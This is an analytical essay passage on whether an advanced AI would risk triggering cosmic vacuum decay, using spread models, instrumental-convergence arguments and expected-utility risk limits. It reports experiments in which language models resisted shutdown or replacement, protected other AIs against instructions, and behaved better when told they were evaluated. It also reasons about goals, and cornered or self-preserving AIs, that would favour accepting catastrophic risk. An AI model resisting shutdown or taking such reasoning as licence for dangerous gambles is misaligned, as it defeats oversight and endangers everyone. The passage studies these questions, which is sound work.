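An appendix to *Destroying the universe* models an AI or civilisation that keeps spreading while some of its settlements trigger decay. In the simplest version, settlement spreads from home at the speed of light, and each galaxy has the same small chance of starting a bubble as soon as someone settles it. N is the expected number of bubbles that would start inside the event horizon.

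A bubble that starts at distance y from home can travel a distance of 1 − y. A galaxy at distance x is therefore destroyed if the distance from home to the starting point, plus the distance from there to the galaxy, is no more than 1. These starting points fill an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, with home and the galaxy as its foci. Its volume is (1 − x²)/8 of the volume inside the horizon, so the galaxy survives with probability e^(−N(1 − x²)/8). For the home galaxy, x is 0 and the ellipsoid is a sphere of radius one half, which matches the limit for a light-speed probe.

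| Expected bubbles (N) | Chance that the home galaxy survives | Chance for a galaxy 99% of the way to the horizon | Share of all settled galaxies that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 99.8% | 95% |
| 10 | 29% | 98% | 64% |
| 100 | 4 in a million | 78% | 11.5% |
| 1,000 | effectively zero | 8% | 1.2% |

When the number of bubbles, N, is large, the surviving share is about 12/N, so it falls in inverse proportion to N rather than exponentially. Most of the survivors are at the frontier, because a bubble that starts behind them moves outward at the same speed as they do and cannot catch up.

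The second version of the model makes settlement slower than light but gives each galaxy a delay, T, before it triggers decay. The delay helps the frontier stay ahead because a bubble's reach shrinks by a factor of e^(−T/H) while the settlers prepare it. H is the Hubble time, which sets the pace of expansion, and Kashyap and colleagues put it at 17 billion years for the far future. The frontier stays ahead if its average speed v, including stops, is at least e^(−T/H) times the speed of light. At 99% of the speed of light, T would have to be at least 170 million years, and at 90% it would have to be at least 1.8 billion. If T were only a million years, the frontier would have to average 99.994% of the speed of light. Below the required speed, the bubbles overtake the frontier and survival falls exponentially with N.

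Speeds that high may be possible, but they are hard to sustain. Kashyap and colleagues consider ships travelling at about 99.995% of the speed of light, where time on board passes 100 times more slowly than outside. At that speed, the faint radiation left over from the early universe would be as warm as a room ahead of the ship, and collisions with dust between the galaxies would also be a problem.

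### What a widely spread AI would have at stake

In the light-speed version of the model, a bubble that starts at a fraction y of the distance to the horizon destroys a share (1 − y)³ of everything the AI could settle. A bubble at home today would destroy all of it, one that started halfway to the horizon an eighth, and one that started nine-tenths of the way there a thousandth. The average loss over all the galaxies inside the horizon is 5% per bubble.

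If such an AI wanted only for some part of itself to continue, self-preservation would no longer be a reason for it to avoid vacuum decay altogether. Decay would then resemble the pandemic in the first row of the hazard table, since it could kill everyone on Earth and leave the AI running elsewhere. The AI would still have reason to prefer distant sites for its dangerous experiments, and a site more than halfway to the horizon would spare the Earth as well.

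An AI would need billions of years to establish settlements beyond a bubble's reach. Even at the speed of light, a probe would take roughly 12 billion years to get halfway to the horizon, while the AI could have the accelerators for triggering decay as soon as it controlled the resources of a solar system or a galaxy. Until it had such distant settlements, a bubble would reach every copy of the AI, except perhaps probes already heading outward at almost the speed of light. Ord also cautions that his limits may not hold if the universe's expansion does not keep accelerating, in which case a bubble might eventually reach settlements that the AI had counted as safe.

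There is also a limit on what the surviving parts could gain. News of an experiment travels at the speed of light, and the bubble travels almost as fast, so any settlement close enough to learn the result is also close enough for the bubble to destroy it. An AI on Earth could safely send a probe to experiment 10 billion light-years away, but it would never learn what the probe found or receive any energy the experiment released. A settlement that cared only about its own survival and benefit would therefore have as much reason for caution as an AI confined to one planet. An AI would have less reason for caution if it valued what happens in places it will never hear from, or if it were willing to sacrifice some of its settlements to benefit others.

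## Which goals make vacuum decay a loss to the AI

Vacuum decay would destroy every copy of an AI that had not yet spread across billions of light-years. Whether that loss gives the AI a reason to avoid decay depends on its goals. An AI might want to survive as an end in itself or as a means to something else, and step 1 of the restraint argument covers both. An AI that wanted neither could still have a strong reason not to trigger decay.

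### Survival as an end and as a means

Suppose the paper-clip AI has built a successor that makes clips faster and has the same goal. If the AI values its existence only as a means, it will let the successor take over its hardware, because that produces more clips, but it will refuse if it values its existence as an end.

Unlike replacement, vacuum decay would also destroy the successor, the factories and every paperclip already made. An AI that cared only about paperclips, and not about its own survival, would lose everything it valued.

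Such an AI can have more reason for caution than one that only wants to survive. A bubble that started just over halfway to the cosmic event horizon would not harm an AI at home, but the paper-clip AI would lose about an eighth of its future clips.

*Existential Indifference* (2026) proposes that advanced AIs should have no attachment to their own survival, so that they would have no motive to resist shutdown. This would remove one reason to avoid vacuum decay, but not necessarily the others. An AI that cares about people could accept shutdown and still regard decay as a disaster because decay would kill them.

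### The case that most goals favour survival

The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain aims, including survival, help with almost any goal. It goes back to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and to Bostrom in 2012, and Alexander Turner and colleagues turned part of it into a theorem in 2021. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains the theorem with a small map. An agent starts at a junction and can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down. Each room has several positions the agent can keep moving between, while shutdown is a single state it can never leave. Every state carries a reward, and the agent wants the largest total, with later rewards counting for less. Across all the ways to distribute a given set of rewards among the states, entering a room is the best choice in at least as many arrangements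 as shutting down, because a room has several places where a high reward might fall and shutdown has only one.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a similar result without assuming that the agent collects rewards step by step. He assumes only that it maximises expected utility, where an outcome's utility is a number for how much the agent values it, and expected utility is the average of those numbers weighted by probability. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, he draws its utilities at random under three conditions:

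1. No outcome has an advantage over any other before the draw.
2. Every possible assignment of utilities has some chance of coming up.
3. The agent is almost never indifferent between all outcomes.

Tarsney then compares situations by the "lotteries" they offer, meaning the probability distributions over outcomes that the agent could bring about. If one situation offers every lottery that another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. This is because the agent's favourite lottery in the smaller set is also in the larger one, so the larger set can't be worse for it, and for some agents it is strictly better.

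Survival fits this pattern. A destroyed agent can do nothing, so it has only one lottery over outcomes. A living agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it has others to choose from. A random agent is therefore more likely to prefer survival to destruction, though it may not.

The same reasoning applies to vacuum decay. An AI that can reliably trigger decay will still have that option tomorrow if it waits, but will have no options left once it triggers decay. Waiting therefore leaves more outcomes possible, unless the delay itself sets back the AI's goals. Only an AI that wants the universe destroyed soon has a reason to act at once.

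Critics have found gaps in these arguments. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow also finds that very capable AIs may tend to keep their options open. But as Thorstad summarises him, an AI with that bias need not try to make its options as likely as possible to last. It could therefore dislike ending everything and still accept a gamble that risked doing so. Gallow adds that removing humans might close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. Vacuum decay would leave none, so by the same reasoning an AI would have some reason for restraint.

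Thorstad separates two claims that people often conflate: that survival or power would help an agent reach its goals, and that the agent will pursue survival or power. He notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it because he also cares about other people and the law. His main target is the claim that AIs would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. The restraint argument requires much less. An AI need only prefer that the universe go on existing, and a modest preference for survival is enough for that. Whether this preference would outweigh a large gain depends on how much risk the AI will accept.

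### One agent in a thousand

Suppose an AI can bring about any one of 1,000 end states, one of which is a universe destroyed by vacuum decay. Its utility for each state is a number between 0 and 1, drawn at random and independently of the others. Each state is equally likely to get the highest number, so on average one such AI in 1,000 would choose the destroyed universe.

Decay ranks first for more agents when the AI has fewer options. If utilities are random, it does so for one agent in ten when there are nine alternatives, and for one in two when there is only one. An AI could have only one alternative if it controlled a trigger for decay but was about to lose everything else to a rival. It would then be choosing between a destroyed universe and whatever the rival wanted.

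Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that the usual arguments for convergence may fail if nobody knows anything about an AI's goals. But they suggest that some AIs may face hostile conditions, in which people constantly destroy and replace them, take the products of their work and frustrate most of their goals. They argue that a wish for self-preservation is more likely to lead to catastrophe in those conditions. Such an AI would also have less to lose from vacuum decay, since it would expect little from the future.

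The one-in-1,000 figure also depends on how one counts the states. "Decay tomorrow" and "ten billion years of factories, then decay" are different histories, and an agent might value them very differently. If 100 of the 1,000 possible histories end in decay, one agent in ten ranks one of those 100 first.

Thorstad uses the same weakness against Turner's theorem. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as ones where the agent might count sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most agents will tend to go there. One could accept this result, but then there would be an easy way to make AIs harmless. One could instead reply that any sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, but then counting states is also a poor guide to whether an agent would avoid shutdown.

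A ranking also doesn't show how much an agent would lose. Tarsney uses two extreme kinds of agent to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents will choose. An agent that is easy to please gives nearly full utility to every outcome except one. For 999 in 1,000 such agents, the destroyed universe is about as good as anything else. An agent that is hard to please gives almost no utility to any outcome except one. For 999 in 1,000 of these, the destroyed universe is almost worthless, as is nearly every other outcome, so decay is a serious loss only if the agent has a real chance of getting the one outcome it wants.

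### Why trained goals are not random draws

Developers train an AI on examples and rewards they have chosen, which makes some goals far more likely than others. Thorstad gives the example of choosing between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives an equally simple set of values, but his upbringing and capacity for moral learning made him unlikely to end up with it. Adding blackmail and murder to the options would multiply the number of bad value systems without making him any more likely to hold one.

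Similarly, people train AIs to write code, answer questions and run businesses, all of which need a world with people in it. An AI that came to value such work would lose it to vacuum decay. On this view, far fewer than one trained AI in 1,000 would want the universe destroyed.

A trained AI might not have a goal that makes vacuum decay a loss, for two reasons. First, training acts on what an AI does, and no training exercise offers a real choice about vacuum decay, so training can shape an AI's preferences about it only indirectly. Second, people state many of their aims as reductions, such as less disease, fewer accidents or fewer errors, and a universe with nobody in it has none of these. A designer who gave an AI such an aim too literally would unknowingly choose one of the rare goals that decay would satisfy.

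Simple systems have already made this kind of mistake. Thorstad describes an agent rewarded for keeping the number of visible dry tomatoes low. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. He doubts that advanced systems would be so literal, because language models understand what people mean. When he asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, it refused to consider giving every human a tumour to speed up the research. But the question was hypothetical and the model lost nothing by refusing, so its answer is weak evidence of what an AI would do if it could carry out the plan.

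### Goals that decay would not frustrate

Whether an AI would regard decay as a loss depends mainly on whether its goal needs the future to contain something.

| Goal | Example | How the AI would regard decay |
|---|---|---|
| To survive | Keep running | A loss |
| To have more of something | Make paper clips | A loss |
| To have less of something everywhere | End all suffering | Attractive |
| To do less of something itself | Never make an error | No better than being off |
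| To raise an average or ratio | Increase average welfare | Attractive if it expects the figure to fall, otherwise a loss or neutral |
| To do well in the futures it lives to see | Win, counting only the cases where it survives | Neutral in itself, attractive as a way to erase failures |
| To kill others | Eliminate humans | Attractive if cheaper methods fail |
| To rule or torment others | Control humans | A loss |
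| To achieve something once | Prove a theorem | Neutral after success |

**Reducing suffering.** Negative utilitarianism, in its simplest form, is the view that the right act is the one that leaves the least suffering. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected that this view would make it a duty to destroy the human race. He imagined a ruler, whom he called a "benevolent world-exploder", with a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly. Using the weapon would reduce suffering, because people would certainly suffer to some extent if they lived on.

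This objection is known as the world destruction argument. The philosopher Simon Knutsson replies that it gives no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism, which counts happiness as well as suffering. That view would also require killing everyone if the killer could replace them with beings whose lives contained more happiness overall. Vacuum decay would not allow such a replacement, because the bubble's interior would collapse before any new beings could live there. A traditional utilitarian AI would therefore choose decay only if it expected the future to contain more suffering than happiness.

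For an AI that cared only about preventing suffering, vacuum decay would be even better than Smart's weapon. Decay would kill animals and any aliens in its path as well as humans, give almost no warning, and prevent life from evolving again. A bubble that started where the AI was would eventually cover everything the AI could ever have reached. Cosmic expansion constantly carries galaxies out of reach, so the AI would have a reason to trigger decay soon.

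*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* gives an AI built to eliminate astronomical suffering as an example of one that might start vacuum decay, because it would have no interest in self-preservation. The paper considers a wish to end suffering across a galaxy the most likely motive for anyone to cause a disaster on that scale. But such an AI would have to survive until it had built accelerators longer than the distance from the Earth to the Sun, so in the meantime it would avoid shutdown and gather resources like an AI with any other goal. An observer who saw it protecting itself could not conclude that it would be careful to avoid vacuum decay.

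**Avoiding errors and penalties.** An AI that wanted only to make no errors itself could switch itself off, so it would not need vacuum decay. An AI that wanted there to be no errors anywhere would be in the same position as the one that wanted to end suffering.

How a designer writes down the score can also matter. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn to act in any environment a computer could simulate. The probabilities AIXI assigns to its next observation can add up to less than 1, and Martin, Everitt and Hutter interpret the missing probability as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it will die. Under this interpretation, death adds nothing to AIXI's total reward.

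Suppose an agent of this kind expects a reward of 0.6 a day for ten days. Its total is 6, which is better than the 0 it gets from dying. If the designer subtracts 1 from every daily reward, the total becomes −4, and death is now better. The subtraction reverses the agent's preference between living and dying, even though it doesn't change how the agent ranks any two ten-day plans. Martin and colleagues found that such changes can turn the agent from "dogmatically self-preserving" to "suicidal".

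Assigning death a value of zero is an assumption, and an agent with other beliefs about death would choose differently. Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) suggests that AIXI would probably kill itself if its upbringing led it to expect the maximum reward forever after death, and probably would not if it expected the minimum. An agent that wanted to die would not normally need to destroy anything else, so vacuum decay would appeal to it only if it expected people to keep restarting it.

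**Averages and ratios.** Suppose an AI wants to maximize the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. So far, 100 billion people have lived with an average welfare of 6 on some scale, and the AI expects 300 billion more with an average of 5. Those future lives would lower the overall average to 5.25, so vacuum decay now would keep it higher. If the AI expected the future average to be 7, the overall average would rise to 6.75 without decay, and decay would be a loss.

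If the goal is an average over only the people alive at the time, decay leaves nobody to average over, and the average becomes zero divided by zero. Decay is then a loss if the AI treats that undefined number as zero, and neutral if it skips the moments with nobody alive. Even an AI that expected the average to fall would usually have better options than decay, such as preventing only the worst lives, because decay ends good and bad lives alike.

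**Counting only the futures in which the AI exists.** According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of reality. In 1998 the physicist Max Tegmark described a thought experiment called quantum suicide, in which an experimenter stands in front of a gun that either fires or clicks depending on such events. If she counts only the branches in which she is alive to hear the result, she should expect a click every time.

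An AI that counts only the futures in which it survives might trigger vacuum decay when it fails, so that its failures don't count. Suppose it can choose between a safe option worth 50 and a gamble with a 1% chance of a result worth 100, and it arranges for decay to follow if the gamble fails. If destruction counts as 0, the gamble's ordinary expected utility is 1. But this AI ignores the futures in which it is destroyed, so it values the gamble at 100 and takes it. Vacuum decay would suit this purpose better than a gun, because it would also destroy the AI's copies and leave no time to notice the failure.

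This reasoning faces strong objections. The many-worlds interpretation may be false, in which case the AI has accepted a 99% chance of destroying everything. Even if the interpretation is true, branches differ in weight, and the physicist Lev Vaidman argues that people should care about their future branches in proportion to that weight. Weighting them this way brings the value of the gamble back to 1. The reasoning also ignores everyone else in the branches that the AI destroys.

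The gamble also depends on a reliable trigger. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out that someone who counts only the branches they survive must include those in which the attempt leaves them alive but badly hurt. For the AI, these are the branches where it loses and the trigger fails. If the trigger fails 5% of the time, then out of every 100 branches the AI survives in one where it won and about five where it lost. Counting only these branches, its chance of having won is about 17%, so the gamble is worth about 17 and the safe option is better. The gamble beats the safe option only if the trigger works at least 99% of the time.

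**Hostile goals.** An AI that wanted every human dead would achieve that through vacuum decay, but while humans live on one planet it has much easier ways of killing them, and most of those would leave it running. Decay would become useful to it only if humans had spread too widely for anything else to reach them. An AI that wanted to rule humans or make them suffer would lose them to decay, so even a very cruel AI could have as much reason to prevent decay as a kind one.

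Vacuum decay is neutral for an AI whose goals have been permanently achieved. If an AI wanted only to prove a certain theorem once, and has done so, decay can't change that. The same is true of a goal with a deadline once the date has passed. But if an AI wants something to stay in place, such as a monument, its goal is never complete, and decay would destroy what it wants to keep.

Bostrom has argued that an agent may never be certain it has succeeded, so an AI told to make a million paper clips might keep counting them forever. If so, it would still have a slight reason to survive. That reason would be easy to outweigh, since an AI that sees a one-in-a-million chance of having failed has only a millionth of its goal's value left to protect.

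An AI for which decay is neutral would not seek it, but would give up nothing to avoid it. If it had some minor interest, such as curiosity about physics at the Planck energy, that interest alone could be enough to make it run a dangerous experiment. But most interests it might have would depend on there being a future, so they would give it a reason to be careful.

### Experiments on self-preservation

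Researchers have not tested how AI models regard vacuum decay, but several groups have tested whether models act to avoid shutdown or replacement. In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research gave language models a task that a shutdown could interrupt. Some models interfered with the shutdown. *Existential Indifference* reports rates as high as 97%, even when models were explicitly told not to interfere.

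Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda argued that conflicting instructions might explain the behaviour, since a model told to finish a task and also to allow a shutdown must disobey one of the two. This objection is weaker when the model is explicitly told not to interfere with the shutdown, but the model could still give the task more weight. Either way, the models seem to have kept running to finish their work, which fits valuing survival as a means better than valuing it for its own sake.

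Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for inconsistency instead. They wrote 1,000 scenarios in which an organisation is considering replacing its AI system with one that scores up to five percentage points better on standard tests. Each model judged every scenario twice with the same figures, once in the role of the current system and once in the role of the proposed replacement. A model showed self-preservation bias if it recommended keeping the current system when in that system's role, but recommended switching when in the replacement's role.

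The rates varied widely among the 23 models, and 13 of them exceeded 40%.

| Model | Share of scenarios with self-preservation bias |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.3% |
| Grok 4 Fast (without reasoning) | 77.7% |

Biased models cited switching costs or operational risks that the scenario did not mention when they played the current system, but dismissed the same costs when they played the replacement. Longer reasoning reduced the bias. For gpt-oss-20b, the bias rate fell from 69.8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 37.9% at the highest.

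Ordinary caution explains part of the result. When a model judged the same scenarios as an outsider, it also often preferred the old system if the improvement was small. As the improvement grew, the outsider switched to the new system, but the biased models in the old system's role kept resisting. The bias also persisted when the old system was a known security risk.

A model might also just be acting out the part it has been given. Some of the wording changes fit this explanation and others do not. Telling one model, Qwen3-30B, to accept replacement cut its rate from 76.6% to 32.1%, so instructions matter a great deal, but they did not remove the effect. Telling it that the new system was a fine-tuned version of itself (the same model with some further training) cut the rate to 67.9%. For the version of the model that reasons before answering, this description cut the rate from 33.2% to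 16.7%. That version also became less biased when told that it was being evaluated, so some low rates may reflect good behaviour under observation.

A low rate need not mean good judgement either. In a separate test with real product names and verified scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by almost any rival in 51% to 100% of trials, even when the rival had lower scores. Migliarini and colleagues suggest that its safety training may have made it too deferential. They also warn that their test measures choices, not motives. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) likewise cautions that a small model's preference for continuing over stopping does not show that it aims to survive.

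Models sometimes protect other AIs as well as themselves. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a 2026 replication of an earlier experiment, asked models to assess failing work by another AI that would be shut down if it failed. In 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and relationship, the five models tended to favour the other AI against their instructions, and did so more when it had cooperated well with them. The direction of the effect matched the original experiment in most scenarios, but the size sometimes differed, and for Gemini 3 Flash the rates were more than 20 percentage points apart.

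The replicators then replaced the other AI with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across the four models they tested, the human received about as much protection as the AI had. This counts against the idea that the models were loyal specifically to AIs. They may instead have treated both as having interests that deserved protection, although the replicators did not investigate the cause. In 99% of the cases where the model Kimi K2.5 broke its instructions, its written reasoning included an acknowledgement of the conflict and a justification, so the behaviour was not always an oversight. If this kind of concern for others carried over to far more capable AIs, it would give them a reason to avoid vacuum decay that did not depend on their own survival.

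## How much risk a self-preserving AI would accept

An agent can want very much to survive and still accept some risk of death, as people do when they drive to work. Step 5 of the restraint argument holds only if an AI that would lose everything to vacuum decay would also refuse any experiment that might cause it, however small the chance and however large the reward.

If the AI is patient, acts as one agent and knows the true probability of decay, its choice depends on its acceptable risk. This is the highest probability of destruction at which it would still run an experiment.

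### Deriving the limit

Let U₀ be the AI's utility if it leaves the experiment undone, U_s its utility if the experiment succeeds, and U_d its utility if the experiment triggers decay. If the probability of decay is p, running the experiment has an expected utility of (1 − p)U_s + pU_d. The AI goes ahead if this is more than U₀, which happens when

p < (U_s − U₀)/(U_s − U_d)

The numerator is what the AI stands to gain, and the denominator is the difference between the best and worst outcomes. Suppose utility is proportional to resources, decay is exactly as bad as having no resources, and success would add a fraction g to what the AI already has. Then U₀ is 1, U_s is 1 + g and U_d is 0, so the limit is g/(1 + g).

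| Gain from success | Highest acceptable risk of decay |
|---|---|
| One part in a million | about 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.99% |
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 100% (resources double) | 50% |
| 9,900% (a hundred times the resources) | 99% |

An AI that would lose everything accepts a risk of almost 1% for a 1% gain. Having more to lose does not make it more careful. An AI with a galaxy accepts the same risk for a 1% gain as an AI with one planet, because the possible gain grows in proportion to the possible loss.

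The same formula implies that a gain of p/(1 − p) would justify a known risk p. The July 2026 post's guesses (a 70% chance that the Higgs vacuum is metastable and, if so, a 20% chance that tiny black holes make it decay) imply a 14% risk from making such a black hole, so the AI would need to expect at least 16% more resources. A minor discovery about quantum gravity would not be worth that much, but a much better source of energy might be.

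The limit also depends on how bad the AI considers decay. If U₀ is 100 and U_s is 101, raising U_d from 0 to 50 raises the limit from 0.99% to 1.96%. U_d might be 50 if, for example, the AI counts every paper clip ever made and half of them already exist. If the AI regards a destroyed universe as worse than having nothing, and U_d is −100, the limit falls to 0.5%. It reaches zero only if the AI considers decay infinitely bad. Such an AI would accept no risk of decay for any reward, but it would also do anything to make decay slightly less likely, however much that harmed everyone else.

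### When more resources matter less

Most people would not bet everything they own on a 50% chance of slightly more than doubling it, because what they would gain is worth less to them than what they already have. Economists call this risk aversion and represent it with a utility curve that flattens as resources grow.

One such curve is U = 1 − e⁻ᴿ, where R is the AI's resources and utility U never exceeds 1. The AI has 63% of the maximum utility at R = 1 and 99.995% at R = 10. With this curve, the highest risk the AI would accept to double its resources is 1/(1 + eᴿ).

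| Resources before the experiment (R) | Limit for a 1% gain | Limit for doubling | Limit for unlimited resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.94% | 47.5% | 90% |
| 1 | 0.58% | 27% | 37% |
| 5 | 0.033% | 0.67% | 0.67% |
| 10 | 0.00043% | 0.0045% | 0.0045% |
| Utility proportional to resources, any R | 0.99% | 50% | 100% |

At R = 10, the AI accepts a risk of about one in 22,000 to double its resources, while an AI whose utility is proportional to its resources would accept one in two. At R = 0.1, it accepts almost as much risk as the proportional AI, so this kind of utility curve makes an AI cautious only once it is close to having all it wants.

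An AI's utility can also grow faster than its resources. For example, an AI with a project that needs a whole galaxy would have little use for half of one. If its utility grew with the square of its resources, it would accept up to a 75% risk of vacuum decay to double them.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) studies the same trade-off for humans, asking how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for the economic growth that AI might bring. His cutoff is 1 − U₀/U_s, which is the formula above with U_d set to zero. The parameter γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to a half of what it was if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3. When γ is above 1, utility stays below a fixed limit however much people consume.

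In Jones's simplest model, society runs an advanced AI for as many years as it likes. Each year raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction, a figure Jones says he made up for illustration. He estimates that Americans today value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. Society should keep running the AI until that ratio reaches 10, the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. At γ = 1 the ratio rises so slowly that society would run the AI for 40 years, multiply its consumption by 55 and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. At γ = 2 it would stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk were 2%, the stopping ratio would be 5, which is below today's ratio, so society should never start.

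In Jones's second model, society takes a single risk of extinction at the outset. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk he finds worth taking for each reward.

| γ | 10% yearly growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% yearly growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
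| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At γ = 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk of extinction, because people who already have plenty are near the upper limit of utility. At γ = 1 or below, infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction, which Jones finds unappealing. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds the same divide when the danger builds up gradually as consumption rises. The planner in its model tolerates very little risk when γ is above 1, however much AI speeds up growth. When γ is 1 or below, the planner tolerates far more risk, and still more when growth is faster.

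Economists usually set γ above 1 because that seems to fit people's behaviour. Nobody has comparable evidence about the AIs that might one day build giant accelerators. Utility would probably level off quickly for an AI whose goal is to run one factory well, but it might never level off for one whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible.

### Gains in safety

Jones's last column matters most for an AI that values survival for its own sake. Halving the death rate raises the cutoff at γ = 3 from 1.9% to 26.5%, because longer life and the risk of extinction are, as he puts it, "in the same units". Extra consumption is worth less the more one already has, but a second century of life can be worth as much as the first.

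Suppose an AI faces a one-in-1,000 chance of destruction every year from rivals, accidents or humans, so it can expect to last about 1,000 years. If it survived an experiment that risked vacuum decay, it would gain a defence that halved the yearly chance, and it could expect to last about 2,000 years. An AI that wanted only to maximise its expected lifespan would accept up to a 50% risk of decay for that defence. A singleton would face fewer threats, so it would gain less from such an experiment.

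An AI close to defeat would accept even more risk. Suppose it has a 1% chance of beating its rivals, defeat would leave it with nothing, and a risky weapon would raise its chance of winning to 10% if building it did not trigger decay. Its expected utility is proportional to its chance of winning, so it would accept a chance of decay of up to (10 − 1)/10, or 90%.

A flattening utility curve does not lower this limit on acceptable risk. The AI either wins or ends up with nothing, so the value of victory cancels out of the fraction. An AI that would otherwise be certain to lose would accept any risk below 100%. A strong wish to survive could therefore make a cornered AI more dangerous, since the experiment might be its only way to survive.

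*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends that companies train AIs to have the flattening utility curve above and pay them for cooperating, so that they would risk losing that pay by rebelling. In its main example, utility is 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. Such an AI would prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of controlling the universe.

With the same curve, the cornered AI would take a guaranteed payment of $11 instead of using the weapon, even if the weapon carried no risk of decay. The payment would give it a utility of 0.104, while the weapon could give it at most 0.1. If its utility were proportional to resources, it would refuse any payment below 10% of everything it hoped to win.

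This approach works only while the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to win. *Risk-Averse AIs* accepts that an extremely powerful AI might be so sure of winning that no offer would persuade it. Such an AI is also the most likely to be able to build the necessary machines.

### Training AIs to be risk-averse

Developers could train an AI to be cautious only on small gambles, and would have to hope that its caution carried over to a choice about the fate of the universe. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether such caution carries over in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They trained the model Qwen3-8B to choose cautiously when the stakes were low, then gave it gambles with astronomically high stakes. Its caution carried over at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude.

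Before training, the model chose the safe option, called "Cooperate", 2% of the time. Training it on example answers raised this to around 70%, training it on pairs of better and worse answers raised it to 52%, and adjusting its internal signals while it ran raised it to 39%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these methods are not yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe. A model that chose safely 70% of the time would have a 97% chance of picking the risky option at least once in ten independent choices.

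Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wrote a document describing an agent with the flattening curve and trained four models to take on that agent's character, instead of training them on gambles. The models never saw the test's format during training, yet they did about as well as models trained directly on it. In two of the four, the caution also carried over better to unfamiliar situations. Both experiments measured how language models answer questions about gambles, which is far from measuring what an AI would do with a dangerous machine and a real reward.

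Tests that use small gambles can also be misleading. *Risk-Averse AIs* describes an AI whose utility curve is 10,000 times gentler than the one in its main example. This AI barely prefers a certain $1,000 to a 50% chance of $2,001, so it looks almost indifferent to risk. But it would take a 51% chance of about $3.94 million over a 50% chance of the universe. An AI whose utility is proportional to money would behave almost identically in the $1,000 test but would choose the 50% chance of the universe.

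### Repeated experiments

An AI that accepts one experiment will probably face others like it. Suppose each experiment multiplies its resources by 1.01 and carries a 0.5% risk of decay. The risk is below the 0.99% limit, so an AI whose utility is proportional to its resources runs the experiment, and the same reasoning applies to the next one.

After 1,000 experiments, a surviving AI would have about 21,000 times its original resources, but its chance of surviving all of them is 0.995 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.7%. The expected value is therefore about 140 times the starting amount. An AI that maximizes expected value and knows these odds exactly would choose the whole series over staying as it was, even though the series would almost certainly destroy it.

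Finite resources would end the series sooner. If an AI already held a tenth of everything it could reach, it could multiply its resources only tenfold. That would take 231 experiments. The AI would have a 31% chance of surviving them all, and its expected resources would be about 3.1 times what it started with. It would have even less reason to run the experiments if ordinary expansion would safely bring it the same resources, because the experiments would then only save time.

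A flattening utility curve also ends the series of experiments, though perhaps not soon enough. With U = 1 − e⁻ᴿ, an AI at R = 10 refuses the first experiment, because the highest risk it will accept for a 1% gain is about one in 230,000. An AI that starts at R = 0.1 accepts about 250 experiments before its limit falls below the 0.5% risk of each one, and by then it has a 28% chance of still existing.

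Philosophers have argued that an agent facing many gambles should stop being risk-averse, because good and bad luck even out over a long run. *Risk-Averse AIs* replies that this would not persuade an agent with the utility curve it recommends, because if such an agent dislikes each of a set of independent bets, it also dislikes the whole set. The philosophers' argument has another weakness in the case of vacuum decay, where luck cannot even out because the first loss ends the series and destroys all earlier winnings.

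When an AI with that curve could lose a fixed sum on a bet, it makes the same choice whether it is rich or poor. But in a decay it would always lose everything, so its possible loss grows with its wealth. This is why the AI at R = 10 is far more careful than the one at R = 0.1.

### The case for waiting

So far, the choice has been between running an experiment now and never running it. A patient AI could also postpone the experiment until it knows more, and it would lose very little by waiting.

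Suppose an experiment would raise an AI's output by 1% for the next billion years. If the AI waited a million years to run it, it would lose 1% of a million years' output, which is one part in 100,000 of everything it expects to produce. Waiting is worthwhile if it would lower the risk of decay by more than about 0.001 percentage points. Jones likewise notes that it may be best to delay a dangerous technology until further work can no longer lower its risk.

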